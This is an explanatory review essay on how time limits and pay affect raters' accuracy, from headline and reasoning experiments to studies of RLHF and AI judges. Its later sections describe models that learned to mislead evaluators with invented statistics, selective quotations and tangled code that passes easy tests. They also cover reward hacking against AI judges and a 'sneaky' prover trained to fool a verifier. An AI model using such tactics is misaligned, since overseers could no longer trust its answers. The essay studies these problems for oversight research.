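In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman varied how much students had at stake in a proposal to make everyone pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students believed the exam might start the following year, and others believed it was ten years off. Those who might have to take it responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to whether the source was a high-school class or a commission under a Princeton professor. Chaiken had reported a similar pattern in 1980. People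 who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, whether or not they liked the communicator, while people who expected to discuss something else were swayed by how likable the communicator was.

Replications have had mixed results. A related finding from 1983 is that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. *Many Labs 3*, a project that repeated well-known experiments in 20 participant pools, failed to reproduce it in 2016. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then attributed the failure to the procedure and found the effect with a revised one. Nine laboratories later tried the revised procedure on 1,219 people. They also found the effect, but it was much smaller, and they could not show that the new procedure worked better than the old one. These experiments compared different kinds of people and did not test distraction directly, but they give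 reason to doubt that the original effects were as large as they looked.

Under these theories, careful thought also protects raters from wrong answers less than it might seem. This research calls an argument "strong" if it produces mostly favorable thoughts when people consider it carefully, whether or not it is sound. A rater with plenty of time and motivation should be harder to impress with credentials, length or a confident tone. But if the rater can't detect the flaw in an argument, careful attention may only make the wrong answer more convincing, as with negative drift in the diffusion model.

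### Six seconds for a headline

Unlike opinions on tuition policy, judgments about the accuracy of news headlines can be scored as right or wrong. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, recruited 837 Americans and analyzed data from 760, after excluding people for reasons such as failed attention checks or unanswered questions. Each participant saw 16 true and 16 false headlines in the format of a Facebook post. Half the participants had six seconds to decide whether each headline was accurate, and the rest had no time limit. Everyone earned five pence for each correct judgment.

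Accuracy was 72.7% without the time limit and 69.6% with it. Discrimination between true and false headlines fell from 1.44 to 1.17, on a scale comparable to *d′*. Both groups tended to answer "false", and time pressure barely changed this bias. The estimated shift towards "true" was 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.13. People in a hurry judged more false headlines true and more true headlines false.

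The three-point difference in accuracy is small, but the time pressure was mild. In a pilot study without a limit, people took a median of 6.9 seconds, so many participants would have finished in about six seconds anyway. Familiarity with a headline was associated with larger differences. Participants were far more likely to call a familiar headline true, and their discrimination was 0.40 lower on familiar headlines, while time pressure lowered it by 0.26. The familiarity result is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which headlines people had seen before.

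Familiarity swayed people towards answering "true" slightly less under the time limit. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging Fast and Slow*, likewise found that the "truth effect", the tendency to believe statements one has met before, does not grow under time pressure.

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had some participants judge each headline twice, first within seven seconds while holding a pattern of five dots in memory, and then with no time limit and no dots. A comparison group judged each headline once, at their own pace. The main experiment had 1,012 participants judging political headlines, and a pre-test had 623 judging neutral ones.

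When people had time to think again, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The estimates imply that the odds of accepting a false political headline fell by roughly a third, as they would if acceptance dropped from 30% to 23%. Bago and colleagues also tested the theory that people use extra thinking to defend their own party, but found no sign of this. Political bias was just as strong in the first answers as in the second.

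The two headline experiments had different results for true headlines. Hurry reduced accuracy on true and false headlines about equally for Sultan and colleagues, while people's quick first answers in Bago's experiment were wrong mainly because they accepted false headlines. The memory task in Bago's experiment might explain this, because it reduced people's attention as well as their time. Stricter deadlines might also matter. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, 60 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They showed no overall bias with eight or six seconds per pair, but were biased towards "same" with four or two seconds. Response bias may therefore change only under severe time pressure. In all the headline conditions, hurried people approved more false headlines.

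When people who had given a quick answer could revise it without a time limit, they still distinguished true from false neutral headlines less well than the comparison group, who had never had to hurry. The same happened with headlines that went against a participant's politics, but not with those that suited them. A first impression can evidently outlast the time limit that produced it. A company that asks raters for a quick verdict and then lets them reconsider may therefore get less accurate judgments than if it had asked once, without hurrying them.

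Extra time may also help some people more than others. Bago and colleagues found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were better at spotting false headlines, and that their advantage was larger in the second answers. Sultan and colleagues also found an advantage for reflective people, but it was about the same with and without the time limit.

### A month's income for a right answer

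In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether people don't try hard enough in experiments that pay very little. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of a different type for a possible bonus. The bonus was randomly set at either $1.30, a standard laboratory payment, or $130, more than the median student's monthly income. One of the two bonus questions, picked at random, counted for payment. The students had up to 100 minutes, and none used all of it.

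The questions were standard tests of faulty reasoning:

- *Reflection questions* have an obvious wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.
- *Base-rate questions* ask, for example, how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, when 1% of women have it, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The answer is about 8%, and most people's estimates are far too high. One version gave percentages and the other gave counts of women, with a diagram.
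- *Card questions* ask which cards to turn over to check a rule. The abstract version concerned numbers and colors, and the familiar version concerned drinkers who might be under age.

The next table shows the effect of raising the bonus from $1.30 to $130. The last column gives the largest improvement within the 95% confidence interval.

| Question type | Time, small bonus | Time, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Change with large bonus | Largest plausible gain |
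|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 157 s | 213 s | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, percentages | 303 s | 445 s | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, counts | 369 s | 560 s | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 175 s | 227 s | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
| Cards, familiar | 106 s | 135 s | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

Only the gain on reflection questions was statistically significant. Another task measured anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, and the large bonus did not reduce that either. The students did respond to the money, working 39% longer across all the tasks for the large bonus. Sixty-eight researchers and graduate-level students had predicted that performance would improve by about 25%.

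The evidence is strongest for the abstract questions, where a gain of even five points is unlikely. The experiment can't rule out a sizeable benefit on the easier versions of the same problems. Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people override a hasty intuition but doesn't supply "the right way of looking at the problem". The reflection questions fit this explanation well. Anyone who pauses to check can see that a 10-shilling ball and a 110-shilling bat cost 120 together, but no similarly quick check exposes a mistake about base rates.

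On average, students were about one percentage point more likely to answer a question correctly for each extra minute they spent on it. If the extra minute caused the increase, it was worth about 65 cents to a student in the high-bonus group, since each question had a one-in-two chance of counting. That is $39 an hour, and the students' median income was about $120 a month. Under the simple model of how long a rater will choose to work, they should have worked much longer than they did.

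The students may have stopped because hard thinking is unpleasant, because they sensed they were getting nowhere, or because they thought they were already right. Enke and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The students' average confidence was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for both the reflection and the card questions, though only 39% of all their answers to the reflection questions were correct. If overconfidence is the main reason they stopped, higher pay would do little to help.

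These results don't prove that the students lacked the ability to avoid the remaining errors. The students chose when to stop, and someone who gave up on the mammogram question after seven minutes might have solved it in forty. But paying students 100 times as much led them to spend only 72 more seconds per question on average, and the extra time did little to improve their accuracy.

### Making people wait

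Experimenters can also make people wait before answering, instead of paying them to think longer. In 2020 Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol compared several ways of making people more reflective in an online experiment with 1,748 participants. They used verbal trick questions, the same kind that Sultan and colleagues used to measure analytical thinking. An example is "If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?" (The answer is second.) Forcing people to wait did not detectably improve their scores, but asking them to justify their answers did, and so did a short training session on common mistakes.

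The training arguably changed the raters themselves. But the people who had to justify their answers had the same knowledge and questions as everyone else, so some of the errors must have come from too little effort. A delay didn't remove those errors, but people can sit through a delay without thinking about the question.

Comparing rushed and delayed answers can also mislead, because rushing may change what people are willing to say. For *Rushing towards virtue*, researchers randomly assigned 1,500 Americans to answer a questionnaire quickly or slowly. The questionnaire measured how far people give answers that make them look good, such as claiming always to be a good listener. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Under Time Pressure, People Tell Us What We Want to Hear*, people who had less than 11 seconds per question gave more of these flattering answers than people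 who had to take longer than 11 seconds or who had no time rule. Here too, the difference came from hurry, since forced delay gave much the same result as no time rule.

The questionnaire had no gold labels, so the experiment did not measure accuracy. Still, a rater in a hurry might choose the answer that seems more respectable to prefer, such as the more polite or cautious one, without deciding which is correct.

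### From headlines to AI answers

The loss of discrimination under time pressure is the finding most likely to apply to people who check AI outputs. Two separate experiments found it with headlines and a third found it with faces, and the diffusion model predicts it. Extra time should make a far larger difference for long answers than the three points that Sultan and colleagues measured, as it did on QuALITY, because long answers contain more to check. Someone reading a one- or two-sentence headline can search their memory and consider whether the story is likely, but they soon run out of things to do, while someone checking a 40-line program can go on finding new evidence for an hour.

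Whether raters will lean towards approval is harder to predict from these experiments. Sultan's participants leaned towards "false", but half of the headlines were false, and people may well expect tricks in a test of misinformation. Sultan and colleagues warn that a realistic mix of true and false headlines could produce a different bias. Raters who have seen a good model get 19 answers right in a row are likely to expect the next one to be right too.

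Enke's results apply best to wrong answers that a rater could spot only with a concept they lack, such as a statistical argument that ignores base rates. But the students had to produce an answer, while a rater checks one. Checking can be easier, since adding up the prices of a bat and a ball takes less insight than working out the price of the ball. It can also be harder, because an AI answer lays out its reasoning, and a rater who follows those steps may never try the problem independently. The headlines came with no such reasoning, and the students in Nairobi were not shown a fluent explanation for the wrong answer of 10 shillings.

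## The experiment in which RLHF-trained models misled time-limited evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judge AI answers under a time limit. Unlike the headline experiments, it gave people an argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. The team trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge the models' work from before and after the training. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved far more of their wrong answers afterwards. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Other researchers have since found serious flaws in how the team trained its models, which weaken the paper's conclusions about RLHF more than its evidence about hurried raters.

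### Two tasks and three rewards

For the reading task, the researchers took questions from QuALITY and cut each question's four options to two, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The model had to pick an option and write a short argument for it. For the coding task, it had to write a Python program for a problem from APPS, a set of difficult programming exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average.

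The researchers started from two existing models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programming. They first trained these to imitate human-written examples, and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- *Task-specific reward, for reading.* A reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The judgments came from an earlier debate experiment, whose judges had no time limit.
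- *General reward, for reading.* A reward model learned from 38,716 preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- *Test-based reward, for coding.* A program earned 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 if it didn't.

The coding reward approximates the judgment of a hurried evaluator. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. Whether a program passed the two easiest tests predicted their verdicts well, with a correlation of 0.59. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, while evaluators' verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

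The experiment shows whether models trained on an imperfect stand-in for human judgment mislead human evaluators who have limited time. Those evaluators did not supply the ratings that trained the models, so the experiment doesn't directly show that hurried ratings produce misleading models, though the coding reward comes close to testing that.

### The evaluators and their pay

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through the freelancing website Upwork, and 20 programmers, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering. After each person had judged ten practice items, the researchers dismissed readers who did badly, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, and programmers who cheated or wrote careless tests. That left 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and ten programmers. An unscreened group would probably have approved even more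 wrong answers, since it would have included the readers who blindly agreed with the model.

Readers had three minutes to study the question, the passage, the two options and the model's argument. Programmers had ten minutes, and could write their own tests and run the program on them. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection.

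Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, which comes to between $30 and $60 an hour at three minutes each. Programmers' pay also depended on their stated confidence:

| Verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Under this pay scheme, a programmer earns the most on average by always claiming to be certain. Someone with no idea whether a program works would average $5 by guessing with full confidence, $3 by guessing at 75%, and $2 by admitting they don't know. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn that the confidence figures aren't true probabilities. Some of the approvals must have been guesses, but the scheme was the same for both versions of each model, so it can't by itself explain why approvals of wrong programs went up.

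### What changed after training

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each set-up. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. If they had included other questions, people might have missed more of the trained model's mistakes only because those mistakes fell on questions that were harder to check. The other figures in the table cover the full sample, weighted to reflect how often the models were right.

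| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' error rate before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

In each set-up, both answers were wrong on about 100 questions. If one person judged each output, the increases in the false positive rate have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

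The changes in the approval and error rates also show whether people rejected more correct answers. Approving more wrong answers raises both rates, while rejecting more correct ones raises the error rate and lowers the approval rate. In coding, the two rates rose by nearly the same amount, so almost all of the extra errors were wrong programs that people approved. With the task-specific reading reward, the error rate rose by 15.6 points and the approval rate by only 6.0. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, about 11 points of the rise in errors came from approving more wrong answers and about 5 from rejecting more correct ones.

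Readers in that set-up ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If half of the model's answers were correct, roughly as expected from a weak model choosing between two options, they approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than correct ones. Before RLHF, they had approved correct answers about 14 points more often than wrong ones. On the same assumption, the gap in favor of correct answers shrank from about 18 points to about 4 with the general reward. Further training on the readers' verdicts would therefore have favored wrong answers in the first set-up and only barely favored correct ones with the general reward.

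Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones could not have produced these results. The rates rose for 71% of readers judging the model trained with the task-specific reward, 76% of those judging the model trained with the general reward, and nine of the ten programmers. The increase was statistically significant in each case, but only barely for coding (*p* = 0.049), where the group was small.

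People were also more confident in their mistakes when they judged output from the RLHF-trained models. Readers more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence, and programmers more often approved wrong programs with 75% confidence. The pay scheme favored claiming certainty, but Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

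### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The reading model often made up evidence. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, and the model wrongly chose the answer that publishers would have more money. The trained model's argument included invented statistics about how many billions open access would add to the British and American economies each year. An evaluator agreed, writing that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Even real figures of this kind would not have shown that publishers gain, because a benefit to a national economy could come at publishers' expense.

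The model also invented evidence before RLHF, but evaluators found much of it irrelevant or nonsensical. RLHF made the invented evidence more convincing and the arguments more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, so anyone who read to the end could see its mistakes. Afterwards, it tended to defend the same option throughout, and its faulty reasoning about causes was harder to spot.

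Sometimes the model used real quotations selectively. In a story about robots called Belphins, the trained model argued that they were an alien race and quoted a passage about coming from beyond the stars. An evaluator accepted this as the evidence needed. A reader who looked up the quotation would have found it in the text and become more confident in the wrong answer. Only a reader with time to read the rest of the story could have corrected the mistake.

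The coding model learned to write programs that passed the kind of test people write. On one problem, the model's program before RLHF passed none of the official tests and failed the evaluator's first test. Its program after RLHF passed 26.8% of the official tests and all four of the evaluator's, and the evaluator was certain that it was correct. A program with that pass rate would pass four randomly chosen official tests only about once in 200 attempts. The evaluator's tests were evidently much easier than the official ones, so a few more like them would probably not have shown that the program was wrong.

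Wrong programs from the trained model were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In another example, the program from before training passed 58.1% of the official tests, compared with 32.6% for the one from after training. But the first program's clear layout let the evaluator see that it had missed a condition. The second was too tangled to follow, so the evaluator relied on three tests, and the program passed them all.

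Programmers often looked first for common mistakes, and the trained model made fewer of those. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue, when tickets cost 25 rubles and people hold notes of 25, 50 or 100. The program written before training checked the notes of the two previous customers without first making sure there were two, and evaluators noticed this quickly. The program written after training avoided this mistake and passed five tests, but it was still wrong.

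An automated check did no better. Wen and colleagues tried a "probe", which checks a model's internal activity for signs of misbehavior. The probe separated good outputs from bad almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger, but it was little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained coding model.

### Effort and the time limit

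Reduced effort is unlikely to explain why evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the model after RLHF, compared with 540 seconds before, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The screening and pay also make low effort unlikely.

The three-minute limit was too short for evaluators to read the whole passage. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, a fairly typical speed for an adult. At that speed, someone could read a fifth of the passage in three minutes. Evaluators also had to read the question, the options and an argument of perhaps 150 words, which left time for about 15% of the passage. Someone who skimmed the passage at twice that speed would still see less than a third of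 it.

More effort would therefore probably have prevented many of the readers' mistakes, because an invented statistic doesn't appear in the passage and the text around a misleading quotation corrects it. QuALITY's careful readers got most such questions right, but they saw only four answer options, with no fluent argument for a wrong one. Wen and colleagues gave no group more than three minutes, so their experiment can't show how many mistakes more time would have prevented.

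The task-specific reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had no time limit, but it never saw the passages. It could learn which arguments the judges had tended to approve, but it could not check whether a new argument matched the text, however carefully the judges had worked. So the fact that a model trained on this reward still learned to mislead doesn't show that having more time fails to protect people against persuasion.

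For the programmers, it is harder to guess how much effort and ability each mattered. They stopped with 42 seconds left on average, so the limit probably affected many of them but maybe not all. More time might have let them work out the right output for a difficult test by hand, or trace a complicated loop line by line. It would have helped less if a programmer didn't think to test an empty list or a very large number. Giving the programmers the official tests would, by definition, have let them catch every wrong program, but it would have changed what they knew and not just how much time they had.

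### The re-analysis

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the team's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR blog-post track, 2026). They had planned to build on the experiment and began by repeating the reading-task training with the general reward. As in the original, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the original team's model from before RLHF chose B in 88.5% of cases.

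The reason was in the code, which cut the text given to the model to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories did not. GPT-4o answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly from the full text, which is some reason to trust its judgment. A model given so little of the story can usually only guess the answer, so it can improve only its argument.

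The reward models had even less information. Both received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper doesn't mention this. Its appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but the main text doesn't point this out or consider what it implies.

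They then fixed the set-up by giving both the model and the reward model the full story, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the model reason before answering, whereas the original had answered first and argued afterwards. Now that the reward model could recognize correct answers, the model learned to give them, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

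This is strong evidence that the missing text kept the original model from becoming more accurate, but weaker evidence about why the model became misleading. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the story for the model again and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but there was no longer any reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rose. So the newer model or the new instructions had removed that pattern even without the full story. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

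Chandna and colleagues' definition also differs from what matters to raters. A model whose accuracy stays at 50% could still become much more persuasive, and only human evaluators could detect that, but they ran no human study. They also reran only one of the three set-ups, because each run took eight expensive processors about three days. They see no reason why the task-specific reward would have avoided the same problems, which seems right, since its reward model lacked the story from the start.

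The coding experiment had similar but milder flaws. Its code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which shortened roughly a third of them, and also limited the programs to 384 tokens. A model with so little space may learn to write dense code, which people find hard to read. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in coding. The test-based reward also had an advantage over the reading rewards because it ran the program and so measured at least part of its correctness.

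### The original team's reply

The original team replied that they had deliberately used a flawed reward to study what happens when a model trains on faulty supervision. They had not prompted the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or rewarded it for deceiving people. In their view, an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional, since every reward based on human preferences can be exploited. They added that many companies with smaller budgets also shorten their training texts.

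The researchers justified withholding the story from the reward model by arguing that people with limited time can't check every claim a model makes against a long article. They treated the reward model as a stand-in for a very hurried rater. The comparison is partly fair, since the human readers had time for only about 15% of the story. But a hurried reader can choose which part to read and can look for a suspicious quotation. A reward model without the story can't detect an invented quotation, so it is easier to fool than a person with three minutes.

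The reply also fits poorly with the original paper, which describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with earlier work that used rewards designed to be exploited. A company that noticed its model was answering questions about stories the model couldn't see would fix this. The re-analysis therefore leaves little support for the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

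### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. People judged the outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy rose in both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

This comparison separates the effect of the reward from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. The perfect reward did not have a similar effect, which it should have if any further training made a model more fluent and so more convincing. The persuasiveness therefore came largely from rewarding things that only resemble correctness.

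In coding, people became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. The reading result was less encouraging because the model's arguments were weak and readers often chose "unsure". The perfect reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers. "Unsure" counted as a rejection, which kept the false positive rate down even though readers hadn't discovered that the answer was wrong. Correct answers with poor explanations also lose approval, which is one reason training on approval would improve a model's arguments whether or not it improved its answers.

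### What survives

Despite the flaws in training, the re-analysis leaves intact the evidence that time-limited raters approve persuasive wrong answers. The evaluators were screened and well paid, and most used nearly all of their time, yet they approved 65% to 70% of wrong reading answers and 48% of wrong programs. An argument can mislead a reader in the same way whether it comes from a realistic training process, a buggy one or a dishonest person.

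A company can't take the 24-point increase as an estimate of what its own RLHF will do to raters' false positive rates, because a better-informed model might improve its answers instead, as the model in the repaired run did. The coding result is a better guide than the reading results, because the coding reward resembled the tests that hurried people write and the known bugs probably explain less of the result. But it still comes from ten evaluators and a model that is tiny by current standards.

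A current model, given the full passage, could raise its reward by answering correctly. But on a problem beyond its ability, it could be in the same position as the original reading model, which could raise its reward only by making better arguments. Raters are also least likely to spot mistakes on such problems.

### Later experiments with AI judges

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems that both the model and its AI judge could see in full. The judge, a smaller model called Flash Lite, read each solution and rewarded the model based on whether it judged the final answer correct. Accuracy rose to 72.6% at first, then declined as training continued, while the reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

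The early improvement supports Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's view that a model will learn to be right when it can, but accuracy later declined even without the bugs, which supports the original team's concern. A developer without an answer key would not have known when to stop training to avoid that decline. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself, so the model soon became better at the task than the judge. When the reward was based on the true answers, the model's accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

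*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an even larger increase in false positives than those among the human readers. When a model trained against three AI judges together and had to satisfy the strictest of them, the share of its wrong answers that they accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, with no change in its true accuracy. A fourth judge, not used in the training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. The model had therefore learned something that leads judges in general to accept wrong answers, much as the coding model's programs passed tests that evaluators wrote only later.

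AI judges can miss errors that no attentive person would. In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small model had to add up the pictures drawn by three children, who made 5, 8 and 28. The total is 41, but a judge several times the model's size accepted 31. Rates measured with AI judges therefore can't simply stand in for human rates. In the same paper, one model's accuracy rose by about five points when it was trained on true correctness but stayed flat under the judge's reward, which agrees with the human results for a perfect reward.

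Models also invent evidence when they have been given the real evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used more than a thousand games based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, in which a model had to persuade another party using only a fixed set of evidence. Reinforcement learning made the model fabricate and misrepresent evidence more often, especially when the other party was hard to persuade. Missing text may explain the QuALITY model's fabrications, but it can't explain these. However, the reward here was for persuasion itself, so the result shows what happens when only approval counts and doesn't measure how often ordinary RLHF has the same effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a milder problem after more conventional RLHF. More than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric and vague,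 evasive wording became more common.

None of these later experiments repeats the human study. A repeat would need some hurried evaluators, others with much more time, and models that were given the full passage in training. One result with AI judges suggests what the human evaluators lacked. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a judge accepted many wrong answers when it simply scored them, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, even though it could see the model's answer. Its earlier mistakes had come from following the argument it was given, not from an inability to solve the problem. A person can also commit to an answer first, but for a question about a 5,000-token story, that means reading the story, which takes about 15 minutes.

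## Checking mathematical solutions in 45 seconds

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, wrong answers became much more convincing when the reward depended on seeming right, and less so when it depended on being right. But an OpenAI experiment from the same year suggests that rewarding only correct answers is not enough to protect raters. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model purely on whether its final answers were correct, and people found its solutions harder to check. The paper studies legibility, meaning how easily a person can check whether a solution is right. Its models, from the GPT-4 family, are long out of date, but its evidence about human raters is still relevant.

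### The raters and their pay

The researchers used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each problem, they took up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each version of the model and assigned these at random to 75 raters. Each rater saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and had 45 seconds to mark each one true or false. The experiment produced 15,983 judgments, a little over 200 per person. The researchers excluded four raters who did no better than chance. No rater worked for more than four hours.

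The 45-second limit was meant to be tight. One sample task, on the combined weight of a frog, a toad and several other animals, is about 260 words long including the question. At 250 words a minute, it takes about a minute to read. The instructions warned raters that they might not have time to read everything and told them to guess from what they had read if time ran out. Raters could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet.

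Raters earned money for completing the work, regardless of accuracy, and got no feedback on their judgments. In the simple model of how long a rater chooses to work, the accuracy bonus was zero, so raters had no financial reason to use all 45 seconds. Some of their mistakes may therefore reflect low effort rather than the deadline. But as with Wen's programmers, the pay was the same for every version of the AI model, so it can't by itself explain the differences between versions. It may have widened those differences, since an unmotivated rater has more reason to give up on a tangled solution.

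### Rewarding only the final answer

For the baseline, a program compared the model's final answer with the known correct answer and rewarded the model only for a match, not for persuading anyone. The model's accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

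Before the model received this training, raters could reliably tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Afterwards they were slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a developer most needs a second opinion. Raters probably slowed down more than the measurements show, because the researchers measured time only for correct judgments and limited every judgment to 45 seconds.

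Some of the extra errors may not have been real mistakes. The researchers classed a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but they asked raters to judge the reasoning. The model often produced garbled arguments that reached the right answer, and a rater who followed the instructions and rejected one may have been marked wrong.

### The training game

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. The "prover" writes solutions, and the "verifier", which had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, scores them. Each round has three steps:

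1. The researchers collect solutions from the prover, half of them correct, and train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover on a separate set of problems, with an instruction that assigns it one of two roles. The helpful prover earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The "sneaky" prover earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
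3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that scored well for the sneaky prover in one round tends to fail in the next, because the verifier has trained on examples of it. The small verifier stands in for a hurried person, in the hope that solutions it can check will also be easy for people to check.

Kirchner and colleagues define success by two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. They prove that, for idealized players, the game is in equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. Soundness holds at equilibrium because, if the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to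 it, and the verifier would then be making an error that a better verifier would avoid.

Real models only approximate this, and the results depend on the size of the verifier. With a verifier a tenth of the usual size, training became unstable, and one answer to a question about a father's age was that he paid 385 dollars. Solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover.

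### Human accuracy and the cost of legibility

Raters became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and raters did as well on its solutions as they had on the original model's, so the game preserved legibility without improving it.

The helpful prover's accuracy improved about half as much as that of a prover rewarded only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their final accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Their reward may have made it larger than necessary, because a correct solution with a below-average score from the verifier earned −1, while a wrong solution that scored just above average received almost no penalty.

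The loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The pair got 56.9% of test problems right, almost the same as the solver alone, while a single model trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. But they didn't test whether people could check the rewritten solutions. The rewriter kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, so raters would still have many wrong answers to catch.

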